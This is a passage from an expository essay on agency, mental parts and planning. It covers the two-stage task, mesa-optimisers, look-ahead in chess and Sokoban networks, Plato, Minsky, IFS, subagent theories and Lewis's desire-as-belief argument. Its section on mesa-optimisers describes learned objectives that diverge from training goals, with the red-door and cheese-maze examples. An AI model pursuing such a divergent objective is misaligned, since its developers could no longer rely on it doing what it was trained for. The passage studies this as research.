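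Someone could do this task with cached values, which are stored scores for how well each action has turned out. A win raises the score of the symbol she chose, whatever happened in between. Researchers call this model-free learning. Alternatively, she could plan, using a model of where each symbol leads:

value of left = 0.7 × value of red + 0.3 × value of blue

value of right = 0.3 × value of red + 0.7 × value of blue.

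Suppose she chooses left, unusually gets the blue pair, and wins. If she relies on cached values, she becomes more likely to choose left again. If she plans, the win might raise the value of blue by 0.2. That adds 0.06 to the value of left but 0.14 to the value of right, so she becomes more likely to switch to right. Here are the predictions for all four cases.

| What happened last time | Cached values | Planning |
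|---|---|---|
| Usual pair, win | repeat | repeat |
| Unusual pair, win | repeat | switch |
| Usual pair, no win | switch | switch |
| Unusual pair, no win | switch | repeat |

Seventeen people did 201 trials each, and their choices showed both patterns. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but how much more depended on whether that choice had led to the usual pair. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% for cached values and 39% for planning. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to unexpected rewards, also reflected a mixture, in similar proportions to the person's choices. Daw and colleagues had expected it to reflect only cached values. So the two strategies may not belong to two separate components.

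Later researchers have questioned what the task measures. Akam, Costa and Dayan simulated both strategies in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015) and found that planning brings no advantage. Planning won on 55.7% of trials, cached values on 55.8% and random choices on 50%. In a simplified version with more predictable transitions and larger differences in the chance of winning, planning won on 64.9% of trials and cached values on 59.4%.

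Akam and colleagues also showed that a habit can look like planning. The rule "after a win at red or a loss at blue, choose left; otherwise choose right" produces every entry in the planning column. A person or animal could learn it by trial and error, without thinking about where left and right lead. The experiment in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) guards against this by occasionally swapping which symbol usually leads to which pair. Because of these swaps, no fixed rule of this kind works for long, but a planner can adapt.

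Planning can also look like a mixture of strategies. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) found that many people misunderstand the task, and that someone who plans with a mistaken model of it can seem to rely partly on cached values. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they replaced the abstract instructions with a story about physical causes and effects, hoping only to reduce confusion, and the evidence that people relied on cached values disappeared.

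Some choices fit neither strategy. *The choice-wide behavioral association study* (Kastner, Yokota and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a large set of results from the task. People who reported more compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts were more likely to switch after winning at the usual pair, though someone following either strategy would tend to repeat their choice. Earlier researchers had concluded that such people plan less. Kastner and colleagues then simulated people who differed only in how often they made these odd choices, and fitted the usual mixture of the two strategies to the results. In 86% of the simulations, the fit wrongly showed a significant link between the symptoms and reduced planning.

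There is still good evidence that people use their knowledge of the task, at least when experimenters have explained the task clearly. It is weaker evidence that they compare the options at the moment of choice. A participant could work out between trials that a win at blue is a reason to choose right, then recall this when the symbols appear. On the process definition, she would have been an optimiser when she worked this out, but not necessarily when she chose.

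### Optimisers that training produces

When a network learns by trial and error, the training process searches through possible settings of the network's weights for ones that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call this process the base optimiser. In 2019 they introduced the term mesa-optimiser for a network produced by this process that itself searches through possible actions or plans. They translate the Greek "mesa" as "below" and chose it as the opposite of "meta".

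A network counts as a mesa-optimiser only if it carries out a search internally and represents the objective by which it compares the results. Hubinger and colleagues call this objective the mesa-objective. They distinguish it from the behavioural objective, which is whatever the system's behaviour appears to maximise. Even a brick has a trivial behavioural objective, which is to behave like a brick. They also warn that a mesa-optimiser is the whole network running a certain kind of algorithm, not a subagent hidden inside it.

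The mesa-objective need not match the score used in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that learns to reach the doors in a series of mazes where every door is red. Its objective could be to reach doors or to reach red things, and nothing in training would distinguish the two. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, a system whose objective is to reach red things would search for those objects just as competently.

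To explain why training might produce a mesa-optimiser at all, they offer a simple model. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidate strategies. Training can supply P bits in total. It can spend them on tuning the network's responses to N different kinds of situation, or on building a search procedure that contributes *x* bits in every situation and costs f(x) bits to build. Each situation then receives

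(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose P is 100 and each bit of search takes 5 bits to build, so *x* can be at most 20. Search alone then gives each kind of situation 20 bits, however many kinds there are. Tuning alone divides the 100 bits among them, so each kind gets 50 bits if there are two kinds and 2 bits if there are 50. With these numbers, search is better whenever there are more than five kinds of situation.

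Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is that every situation needs a completely different strategy. A heuristic such as "look for checks" helps in millions of chess positions, so tuning achieves more than the model implies. The model also ignores the time that search takes, though Hubinger and colleagues recognise elsewhere that pressure to answer quickly should favour heuristics, because training can do the slow work in advance.

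They thought that if a network could learn to play chess well without a search procedure written by programmers, it would plausibly have to learn something like a search of its own. The best chess programs in 2019 combined a network with a hand-written search procedure.

### Do trained networks look ahead?

Such a network now exists. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine, normally combines a network with a hand-written search, but the network alone has reached a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. It has 15 layers, which run only once per move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues asked whether the network considers future moves. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that it solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White gives up a knight on square g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate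 on h4.

The network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues replaced the activity on one square at a time with its activity on a slightly altered board. In layer 10, doing this to the third move's landing square (h4 in the example) reduced the odds of the correct first move by as much as a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the square that differs on the altered board and the first move's landing square, the most important had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%. The researchers also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

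This is strong evidence that the network represents a later move and uses it to choose an earlier one. It doesn't show that the network searches, because Jenner and colleagues tested only whether it follows one line of play, not whether it compares several. The network also learned by imitating moves that an earlier version of Leela found with an explicit search, so it may have learned which moves search finds without learning to search.

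Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves and found that the seventh is near the network's limit. Cruz also studied 609 positions with an alternative line of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, so it seems to keep more than one line available. But the squares of the opponent's replies had little direct effect when they differed from the player's own squares. That would be strange in an ordinary chess search, where the opponent's best reply determines whether a move is good. A probe could still find information about those replies, so the network may use them less directly.

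The network can also look ahead correctly and then play something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would play if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which stopping at a middle layer would have given the right move but the final output was wrong. Most involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found were still present in these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's activity away from its bias towards safe play, it solved 71.7% of them.

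Besides choosing moves, the network estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97% of the puzzles, it rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move it chose. A system that chose by comparing those estimates would have played the right move. The network therefore seems to fall between search and stored responses. It works out at least one promising line, then weighs it against learned habits that can override it even when they are wrong.

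The evidence for search is better in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible. One network that plays the game runs the same layers several times before each move, and it solves more levels if it gets extra time at the start. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues trained probes to read from the network's activity which way it would next push a box off each square. The probes showed plans forming over successive passes, extending forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares. When the researchers altered the activity to indicate a different route, the network tended to take that route.

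Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues then traced some of the mechanism in a similar network with 1.29 million weights. Some connections extend a route one square at a time. When routes conflict, the most strongly active one survives and the others fade, so the strength of activity works somewhat like a score. This comes close to what Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimiser, since the network builds alternatives and chooses among them. Unlike a textbook search, the network plans for each box separately and never represents the future position of the whole board.

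Language models also seem to plan ahead when they write verse. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which didn't rhyme. The model therefore represents a word it is aiming for and chooses the earlier words to suit it, which makes the word a goal in the strict sense. It also had two candidates ready at once, but the experiment doesn't show that it compared the lines they would lead to.

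## Can the parts of a mind be agents?

People often describe a conflict of motives as a disagreement between parts of themselves. A woman whose alarm goes off may say that part of her wants to get up and part wants to stay in bed. She could mean only that she has two conflicting desires. Taken literally, though, her remark implies that she contains subagents, which are parts of a mind that have their own beliefs and goals.

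### Plato's divided soul

Plato argues in the *Republic* that the soul has parts. His premise is that one thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and toward the same object. A man who stands still while waving his arms is no exception, because one part of him is at rest and another is moving. Plato then treats wanting something and refusing it as opposites. People are sometimes thirsty and yet refuse to drink, so he concludes that the soul must have one part, appetite, that urges them to drink and another, reason, that forbids it.

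Plato adds a third part, spirit, with which people get angry. In his example, Leontius wanted to look at the bodies of some executed men but was also disgusted by the idea. He covered his face, then gave in, ran up to them and cursed his own eyes. Plato concludes that anger can oppose appetite. He thinks it also differs from reason, because small children are full of anger before they can reason.

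The argument assumes that wanting a drink and refusing it are opposites in the way that rest and motion are. Alasdair MacIntyre objected in 1966 that a man cannot both drink and not drink, but he can have both desires. Barry and Nally outline a reply in *Two Kinds of Mental Conflict in Republic IV*. Souls tend to do what they want, other things being equal. In a soul without parts, other things always are equal, so a soul with both desires would have to both drink and not drink, which is impossible. This reply seems to assume that one desire cannot hold back another unless the two belong to different parts. Yet, as Barry and Nally point out when discussing another reading of Plato, two equal and opposite forces can act on a body without parts, and the body stays where it is.

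The argument may also produce too many parts. Duncombe, in *The Role of Relatives in Plato’s Partition Argument, Republic IV 436b9–439c9*, considers someone whose appetite wants a hot drink but rejects anything sweet. If the only drink available is hot and sweet, the argument would divide appetite in two, and further likes and dislikes would divide it again. Duncombe answers that thirst and its opposite are both directed at drink as such, so a conflict over one kind of drink doesn't divide appetite. It is less clear how this answer applies to everyday conflicts, which are mostly about particular things, such as getting up at six.

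Even if the soul has parts, they need not be agents. Singpurwalla's *The Tripartite Theory of Motivation in Plato's Republic* sets out the evidence that Plato thought they are agents. Appetite wants money because money buys what it wants, which looks like reasoning about means and ends. The parts try to persuade one another and can reach agreement. Plato compares them to a human being, a lion and a many-headed beast living inside one person. But if appetite has its own aims and calculations, it could presumably want something and also judge that it would be better not to have it. Plato's argument would then imply that appetite has parts of its own, and the homunculus regress would begin again.

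Singpurwalla suggests a reading that avoids this. A stick half in water looks bent even to someone who has measured it and knows it is straight. Plato explains this too by dividing the soul into a part that trusts calculation and a part that trusts appearances. On Singpurwalla's reading, a drink can look good much as the stick looks bent, and the desire for it is a judgement based on that appearance. The parts are then different sources of judgement, and neither has to contain a smaller reasoner.

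### Minsky's mindless agents

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, used "agent" for something much simpler than a subagent. He explains in the section *The Agents of the Mind* that his agents have no thoughts or feelings, so his theory avoids the homunculus regress. His main example, in *The World of Blocks*, is a child building a tower. An agent called Builder turns on three others: Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts another block on it, and End checks whether it is high enough. Add activates Find, Get and Put, which depend on still simpler agents for seeing, grasping and moving.

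Minsky's Builder knows how to build towers when seen from outside, but inside it is a few switches that turn other switches on and off. He calls the same thing an "agency" when describing what it achieves and an "agent" when describing how it works. No single part contains the knowledge, so an explanation has to cover how the agents are connected as well as what they are.

Some of these agents are more complicated than their names suggest. Find must not pick a block that is holding up the tower, so it has to take account of what the child is building. When an agent has to do something complicated, Minsky's rule is to replace it with a group of simpler agents. He, Seymour Papert and their students had already built a robot that stacked blocks using hundreds of small programs. The robot shows that the approach can work for blocks, but not that children's minds are organised that way.

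Minsky can also explain conflict without giving the conflicting parts any beliefs. In his account, when the child wants both to build the tower and to knock it down, a long conflict between the agents for building and wrecking weakens the larger agency for play that contains them, until hunger takes over and the child goes off to eat. He does allow agencies to have goals. The book's *Glossary and Bibliography* defines a goal as a representation of an imagined final state, held by an agency that acts to reduce the difference between that state and the present one. A person's agencies can have different goals without the person being aware of them.

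Dennett's picture of ever simpler homunculi was similar. In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) still thought it basically right, but regretted describing the homunculi as a committee, which suggests an orderly bureaucracy. A computer is orderly in that way, because every circuit gets the power it needs regardless of what it contributes. Dennett had come to think that neurons must compete for energy and raw materials, and that the ones that connect most usefully with others do best. He wrote that he had stopped dividing the homunculi "at least one step too early".

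On this view, the smallest parts are more like agents than Minsky's switches are. But Dennett compares neurons to yeast cells and denies that they are conscious in any rich sense. A neuron that competes for supplies has no opinion about whether the person should get up. Competition between neurons might help explain why large-scale urges conflict, but Dennett doesn't show how it would produce any particular conflict.

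### Interests that bargain

The psychiatrist George Ainslie has a more detailed theory of why people's motives conflict. It rests on how the value of a reward falls with delay. In many experiments with animals and people, the value is roughly

V = A / (1 + kD),

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and *k* measures impatience. Suppose the woman values an extra hour in bed at 5 and the benefit of an early start, which she will feel at nine o'clock, at 10. Let *k* be 1 when D is in hours. At ten in the evening, the lie-in is eight hours away and worth 5/9, or 0.56, while the early start is worth 10/12, or 0.83. She sets the alarm. When it rings at six, the lie-in is worth 5 and the early start only 10/4, or 2.5. If each hour of delay reduced value by the same proportion, her ranking would never change.

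Ainslie describes the result as a conflict between interests, where an interest is roughly the set of motives and learned tactics that serve one kind of reward. The long-range interest can act in the evening by putting the alarm clock across the room, so that she must get up to turn it off. She can also tell herself that if she stays in bed today, she will do so every day. She is then choosing between two series of rewards, and most of the rewards in both are still far enough away that the larger ones seem better.

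Experiments support both tactics. In 1974 Ainslie gave ten pigeons a key that produced a little food at once, although they would get more if they waited. Most pecked it nearly every time. When they could peck another key beforehand to keep the tempting key from becoming available, three of the ten learned to do so consistently. In 2001 Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello found that students were more willing to wait for a larger reward when they chose for several weeks at once.

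These results are good evidence that preferences reverse over time and that animals can sometimes prevent the reversal, but weaker evidence that parts of a mind are agents. The formula describes one process that ranks rewards differently at different moments, and the woman's evening and morning interests have the same information, memory and skill. Her choices at one time affect her options at another, much as two people's choices affect each other's options, so it is useful to describe them as bargaining even if two bargainers never exist at once.

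### Internal Family Systems

Therapists who use Internal Family Systems (IFS) treat parts as agents in a much fuller sense. Richard Schwartz, a family therapist, developed the method in the 1980s. He divides parts into managers, which try to keep daily life under control; exiles, which carry painful memories; and firefighters, which act when those memories break through, for example by making the person want to drink. A manager might believe that trusting anyone leads to betrayal, and aim to keep people at a distance. The therapist helps the patient ask this part what it fears. Schwartz also holds that everyone has a calm and compassionate Self that is not one of the parts. This may be a helpful guide to therapy, but it doesn't explain how something inside a person can understand and comfort others.

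Most of the clinical evidence concerns post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). *Internal Family Systems (IFS) Treatment for PTSD and Comorbid Conditions* (Hodgdon, Anderson and colleagues), an early pilot with no control group, found that only one of 13 patients who completed 16 sessions still had the diagnosis at the end. *Efficacy of an Online, Group-Based Internal Family Systems (IFS) Intervention on PTSD* (Tobiasz Veltz, 2025) pooled four studies with 76 participants and found that symptoms fell by roughly 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations. That is a large improvement, but it is only the change from before treatment to after, and people who seek help when they feel worst often improve anyway.

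*A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment* (Joss, Comeau and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 30 patients with PTSD to an internal family systems (IFS) programme and 30 to a nature-based stress reduction programme with the same number of sessions. The IFS patients attended more group sessions and were more satisfied. Symptoms fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. A trial of this size would reliably detect only a large difference, so IFS could still be moderately better or worse.

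Even a clear advantage for IFS would not show that the parts exist, since talking to an imagined part might help by making people less harsh toward themselves. As with fragmented belief, the theory would be easier to test if it implied that a part's contents become active together and that one part can lack information that another has. The nearest experimental evidence comes from dissociative identity disorder, in which patients seem to switch between separate identities. In 2003 Rafaële Huntjens and colleagues tested patients who reported that one identity could not remember words another had learned, but the patients' performance on memory tests showed that the information had carried over. If information passes between identities even in this disorder, it presumably also passes between parts in ordinary indecision, which gives us less reason to say that a part has its own beliefs. Talk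 of parts may then add little to saying that one person has conflicting desires and pays attention to different ones at different times.

### Committees with vetoes

In 2019 the AI researcher John Wentworth argued for subagents using only patterns of choice. Suppose someone would trade a plain cheese pizza for one with pepperoni or one with mushrooms, and would trade either of those for a pizza with both. But she wouldn't trade pepperoni for mushrooms, or mushrooms for pepperoni. Wentworth pointed out that a committee of two would make the same choices if one member cared only about pepperoni, the other only about mushrooms, and each could veto any trade that made things worse by their own standard.

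One could still describe this person by a utility function that scores the two toppings equally, adding that she doesn't bother to trade between equals. That fails in a slightly richer example from *Why Not Subagents?*, which Wentworth wrote with David Lorell in 2023. Two people, David and John, share a pizza and accept a new one only if both prefer it. The table gives the utility of each topping for each of them:

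| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David will swap mushroom for pepperoni. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. They also refuse both of these trades in reverse. If refusing to trade in either direction means that two toppings are equally good, then mushroom equals anchovy and anchovy equals pepperoni, so mushroom should equal pepperoni. But the pair prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so no single utility function fits their choices.

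People's choices sometimes depend on what they already have. In a 1989 experiment by Jack Knetsch, 89% of people given a mug kept it when offered a chocolate bar instead, and 90% of those given the chocolate kept it when offered a mug. Of the people given neither, 56% chose the mug. A committee with one member who prefers mugs and another who prefers chocolate would refuse both trades if either member could veto them. But so would a single process that gives extra weight to losses. If both items are worth 3 and losses count double, either trade means losing 6 to gain 3.

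Wentworth showed that any set of preferences over a finite number of options can be described as a committee with vetoes, provided the preferences never run in a circle. So being able to describe a mind this way is no evidence that it contains separate members, and several different committees may describe it equally well.

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such a committee would last, after an objection from Nate Soares. In *Why Not Subagents?* he and Lorell argue that the members would do better to sign a contract. John gives up his veto on changes from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on changes from anchovy to pepperoni. They can let chance decide when each promise applies, so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. Suppose the contract moves 10 percentage points of probability from mushroom to anchovy and 10 from anchovy to pepperoni. Pepperoni then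 replaces mushroom a tenth of the time, which raises each person's expected utility by 0.1. Repeated contracts of this kind would leave the committee with a single ranking, and it would act like one agent with one utility function.

Wentworth and Lorell list several problems with this argument. The members must expect the same trades to come along, and the basic version has them plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Bargaining could also break down. Sami Petersen argued in the same year that an agent can leave gaps in its preferences and still avoid choosing a plan that is worse by its own standards, if it follows a suitable rule of choice. In a human mind, it is also unclear how a part could make a binding promise, since the woman's evening self can move the alarm clock but can't sign a contract with her morning self.

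### Coalitions of subagents

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2025 that agents are coalitions of subagents that both compete and cooperate. He defines a subagent as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals, so how many subagents a person has depends on how much consistency is required. A strict standard might limit a subagent to someone's beliefs and desires about one object, while a whole ideology could be one subagent under a looser standard.

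Ngo's target is the usual way of combining agents. By a theorem of John Harsanyi's, under certain assumptions a group that maximises expected utility must maximise a weighted average of its members' utilities. Suppose Alice and Bob have ten cakes to divide and each cares only about how many he or she gets. If *a* and *b* are their shares and *w* is Alice's weight, the group maximises

w · a + (1 − w) · b.

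If Alice's weight is 0.6, giving her all the cakes scores 6 and an equal split scores 5, so she gets them all. If her weight is below 0.5, Bob gets them all. At exactly 0.5, every division scores 5, and even a tiny outside incentive could decide which one is chosen. No weight makes an equal split better than every other division. They could toss a coin, but the loser would have a strong motive to back out.

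The example depends on each cake being worth as much as the last. If utility were the square root of the number of cakes, with equal weights, an equal split would score (√5 + √5)/2, or about 2.24, while giving all ten cakes to one person would score only √10/2, or about 1.58. One reader of Ngo's proposal made this point, and added that if each extra cake were worth as much as the last, Alice should gladly accept an even chance of getting all ten. Ngo agreed, but replied that such deals are fragile because Alice and Bob may lie about what they want, and whoever learns that no more cake is coming will be tempted to cheat. He proposes that they agree on a procedure that rewards honesty, such as one person cutting a cake and the other choosing a piece.

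Ngo suggests three procedures for the subagents of a mind. They would settle what to expect through a prediction market, buying shares in claims they think are underpriced, and the prices would serve as the whole agent's beliefs. The subagents would choose plans by auction. The winner would carry out its plan and collect the resulting reward, so no sensible subagent would bid more than it expected to gain. They would settle values by a vote in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A small group could lose everything in such a lottery, so its members would have a reason to back a compromise.

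Prediction markets and auctions are well-understood ways of combining the judgements of separate agents. Ngo conjectures that ideal bargaining between subagents would lead to something like this arrangement, but he calls the work vague and tentative, and says his preference for an auction is a hunch. He offers no experimental evidence that human minds contain prices, bids or ballots. He wants to combine the idea with active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats goals as a kind of belief. He thinks active inference lacks an account of conflict between goals.

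Another difficulty is how much a subagent must be able to do. Ngo expects the same theory to apply at every scale, with subagents made of smaller subagents. But a cluster of beliefs and desires about one object may not be able to trade, bid for plans or judge when to compromise. If every cluster can do these things, the coalition's members already have much of the intelligence that the coalition was supposed to explain. Minsky's agents avoid this problem because they only switch one another on and off.

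### Shards

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed a more modest kind of part, which they called a shard. A shard is a set of learned responses that a particular context triggers and that similar past rewards have strengthened. Suppose a baby happens to grab a cup of juice and drinks from it. The reward strengthens whatever in the baby's brain led to the grab, so the baby becomes more likely to reach for juice when it sees some. Later, when the child has learned its way around the house, the same shard may favour a plan to go to the kitchen. Other shards, such as one for being near a parent, favour other plans. Which shards are active depends on where the child is and what it is thinking about.

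So a shard could begin as something like a heuristic and end up as something like a small agent. People disagree about whether heuristics and agents are two ends of one spectrum. The two seem to differ in kind, because an agent represents an outcome and uses beliefs about how to reach it, so it can find a new route when the old one is blocked. A rule such as "reach for juice when you see it" doesn't represent an outcome, and adding more rules of that sort doesn't change this.

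But some cases are in between. For example, illness at first put the rats off only the second of the two actions that led to sugar, so knowledge of the outcome was guiding only part of their behaviour.

Turner and colleagues found another mixed case in 2023, in a network trained to guide a simulated mouse to a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the corner and sometimes to the cheese, more often the cheese when it was close to the mouse's path. The researchers identified eleven channels, or groups of units, that track where the cheese is, and could often send the mouse to a square of their choice by altering them. So this part of the network represents a destination and helps steer the mouse there, which is more than a fixed response to a cue. It still depends on the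 rest of the network to find a way through the maze, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it has beliefs of its own.

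## Are beliefs and desires one kind of state or two?

The best-developed attempt to reduce one kind of mental part to another tries to reduce desires to beliefs. Some philosophers hold that wanting something is believing that it would be good, and some neuroscientists hold that wanting something is predicting it in a particular way. If either group is right, a theory of the mind needs one fewer kind of part. Both groups disagree with David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that no belief requires a particular desire, even in a perfectly rational person.

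### Wanting something and believing it good

David Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1988) defends Hume's view against a case that seems to refute it. Your philosophy department must choose between Neiss, who is friendly and fair-minded, and Meane, who is neither but is slightly better at philosophy. You would much rather have Neiss as a colleague, but you vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good. A belief seems to have moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that both warm desires, like the desire for Neiss's company, and cold ones, like the desire to hire the best candidate, can move people.

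An opponent of Hume could answer that this cold desire is nothing more than the belief that hiring the best candidate would be good. Lewis made that idea precise enough to test. Let C(X) be how confident a rational person is that X is true, and let V(X) be how much she wants X, on a scale from 0 to 1. The thesis is that for every proposition A there is another proposition, A° (pronounced "A halo"), which means roughly *it would be good if A*, and that

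V(A) = C(A°).

So if a woman is 70% confident that a new tram line would be good, she wants the line to degree 0.7.

Lewis argued that nobody can satisfy this equation and also learn from evidence in the standard Bayesian way, which is to rule out whatever the evidence excludes and keep the relative probabilities of everything else the same. The simpler version of his argument, from 1996, relies on a claim that later writers call invariance: learning that A is true does not change how much a person wants A. In the decision theory Lewis used, V(A) is an average over the ways A could be true, weighted by how likely each would be if A were true. News that the council will build the tram line leaves that average alone. But if the news doesn't change how much the woman wants the line, then by the thesis it can't change her confidence that the line would be good either:

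C(A° | A) = C(A°).

The left side is her confidence that the line would be good, given that the council builds it. Suppose she starts with four equally likely possibilities.

| | The line would be good | The line would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| The council builds it | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The council doesn't build it | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Her confidence that the line would be good is 1/2, and it is also 1/2 given that the council builds it, so the equation holds. Then a well-informed friend tells her that the council will be missing something good if it doesn't build the line. This rules out the bottom right cell and leaves each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. The line would be good in two of these, so her confidence that it would be good rises to 2/3. But it would be good in only one of the two cells where the council builds it, so her confidence given that the council builds it is still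 1/2.

The thesis now implies that she wants the tram line to degree 2/3, but would want it only to degree 1/2 if she learned that it was coming. On Lewis's theory, the friend's remark also should not have changed how much she wants the line, because it ruled out only a case in which there is no line.

Weakening the thesis so that desire only roughly matches belief doesn't help, because the gap can be large. Suppose *the council builds the line* and *the line would be good* are independent, and each has a probability of 10%. The same remark then raises her confidence that the line would be good to about 53%, but her confidence that it would be good given that the council builds it stays at 10%.

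Lewis concluded that the thesis is false. If he is right, this counts against the reduction, because a state can't fail to match itself. But the reduction would not follow even if the thesis were true. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, point out that the thesis only requires a rational person's desires to agree with her beliefs about what is good. Two separate states could agree in this way, just as two accurate clocks do.

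### Replies to Lewis

Hájek and Pettit's *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004) accepts the proof but points out that it treats A° as the same proposition throughout, even as the woman's confidence changes. If "the line would be good" means something like "I approve of the line", the sentence may express a different proposition after the friend's remark, and her confidence in that proposition could be exactly what the thesis requires.

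Lewis had anticipated this reply and thought it too easy. After the remark, the woman is also 1/2 confident that a coin she hasn't looked at landed heads, but her desire for a tram line is not a belief about the coin. The reply therefore needs a good reason for A° to change as it does. Hájek and Pettit find one in theories of right action. On one such theory, the right act for a person is the one that leads to the most good by her own expectations, so what is right for her changes when her expectations do. This could preserve a link between wanting to do something and believing it right. The reply does less for the reduction if "good" means "I approve", because the belief is then about the woman's approval, which is already much like a desire.

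*Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) instead separates facts from values. If the woman's beliefs about what will happen are independent of her beliefs about what would be good, then learning a plain fact, such as that the council has raised the money, cannot make the equation false. The friend's remark can, because it mixes fact and value. Where the two kinds of belief are connected, Bradley and List think we should give up invariance. For example, if the council usually builds only worthwhile lines, learning that it is building this one is a reason to think better of the line.

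The first part of this reply has a drawback, since much ordinary advice mixes fact and value in this way ("you'll be sorry if you miss it"). Lewis also has an answer to the second part. When the woman asks herself how much she wants the council to build the line, she can already take into account what its decision would tell her.

That answer suggests a different thesis, which Huw Price proposed in 1989. How much she wants the line equals her confidence that it would be good *given that the council builds it*. In the example this is 1/2 both before and after the friend's remark, so there is no conflict. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that the original thesis comes to much the same thing if we interpret it properly. Campbell takes a single proposition H, *a good state of affairs obtains*, and derives

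V(A) = C(H | A).

Campbell concedes that Lewis could object on other grounds, because Lewis had also argued that no proposition has a probability that always equals a conditional probability.

The formula is consistent, but it is doubtful that it reduces desire to belief. If H were the same for everyone, rational people with the same beliefs would all want the same things. Lewis thought this view was coherent, but not the kind of opposition to Hume he had set out to refute. Campbell avoids that consequence by letting H differ from person to person. But then two people could have the same beliefs and still want different things, as Hume's followers say they can. Something about each person must then determine which outcomes count as good for her, and it plays the role of a desire.

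Others have changed the thesis or the decision theory. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) proposed that a rational person wants something in proportion to its expected goodness. A tram line with a one in four chance of doing eight units of good, and otherwise none, would have an expected goodness of two units. Broome thought followers and opponents of Hume should both accept this, so it can't settle their dispute. In *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) found that Broome's proposal too holds only in trivial cases, given three other reasonable conditions.

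Byrne and Hájek suggested in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* (1997) that the original thesis might survive in causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would cause rather than what it would be evidence for. Williams replied in *Counterfactual desire as belief* (2010) that versions of Lewis's argument also apply to the common formulations of that theory. Bradley and Stefánsson reject Lewis's proof because invariance fails in the standard form of his decision theory, where V measures how welcome a piece of news would be, and what a person already knows is no longer news to her. But they refute the simple thesis with their own counterexample. They can defend a version with many degrees of goodness only by letting the propositions about value vary, much as Hájek and Pettit do.

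### Desire as prediction

Predictive processing is a theory of the whole brain that offers a different reduction. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts the signals from the senses and compares its predictions with the signals that arrive. It can reduce a mismatch either by changing the prediction or by moving the body so that the prediction comes true. Researchers call the second process active inference, though many now use that name for the whole theory.

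The weight, or "precision", given to each source of information determines whether the prediction or the world changes. Suppose the woman's hand is 30 cm from a mug of tea, and her brain predicts that the hand is on the mug. If the signals from her arm get nine times the weight of the prediction, the combined estimate is that the hand is 27 cm away. The prediction changes to fit the signals, so it behaves like a belief. If the prediction gets nine times the weight of the signals, the estimate is 3 cm. The prediction then persists and reflexes move her arm until the signals match it, so it behaves like a desire.

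The philosopher Andy Clark argues in *Beyond desire?* that desires are webs of prior "beliefs", meaning expectations the brain has before it receives evidence. Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who developed active inference, has called this picture a desert landscape because it contains predictions but no separate goals, rewards or desires.

The best-known objection is the dark-room problem. An animal that only minimised prediction error should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in the room would surprise it. Defenders of the theory reply that animals also predict that they will be warm and well fed. An animal in a dark room gets hungry, the error grows, and it has to leave and find food to make its prediction true. It keeps predicting that it will be well fed even when it is hungry. The reply explains why animals leave dark rooms, but it gives some predictions the role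 that drives have in other theories.

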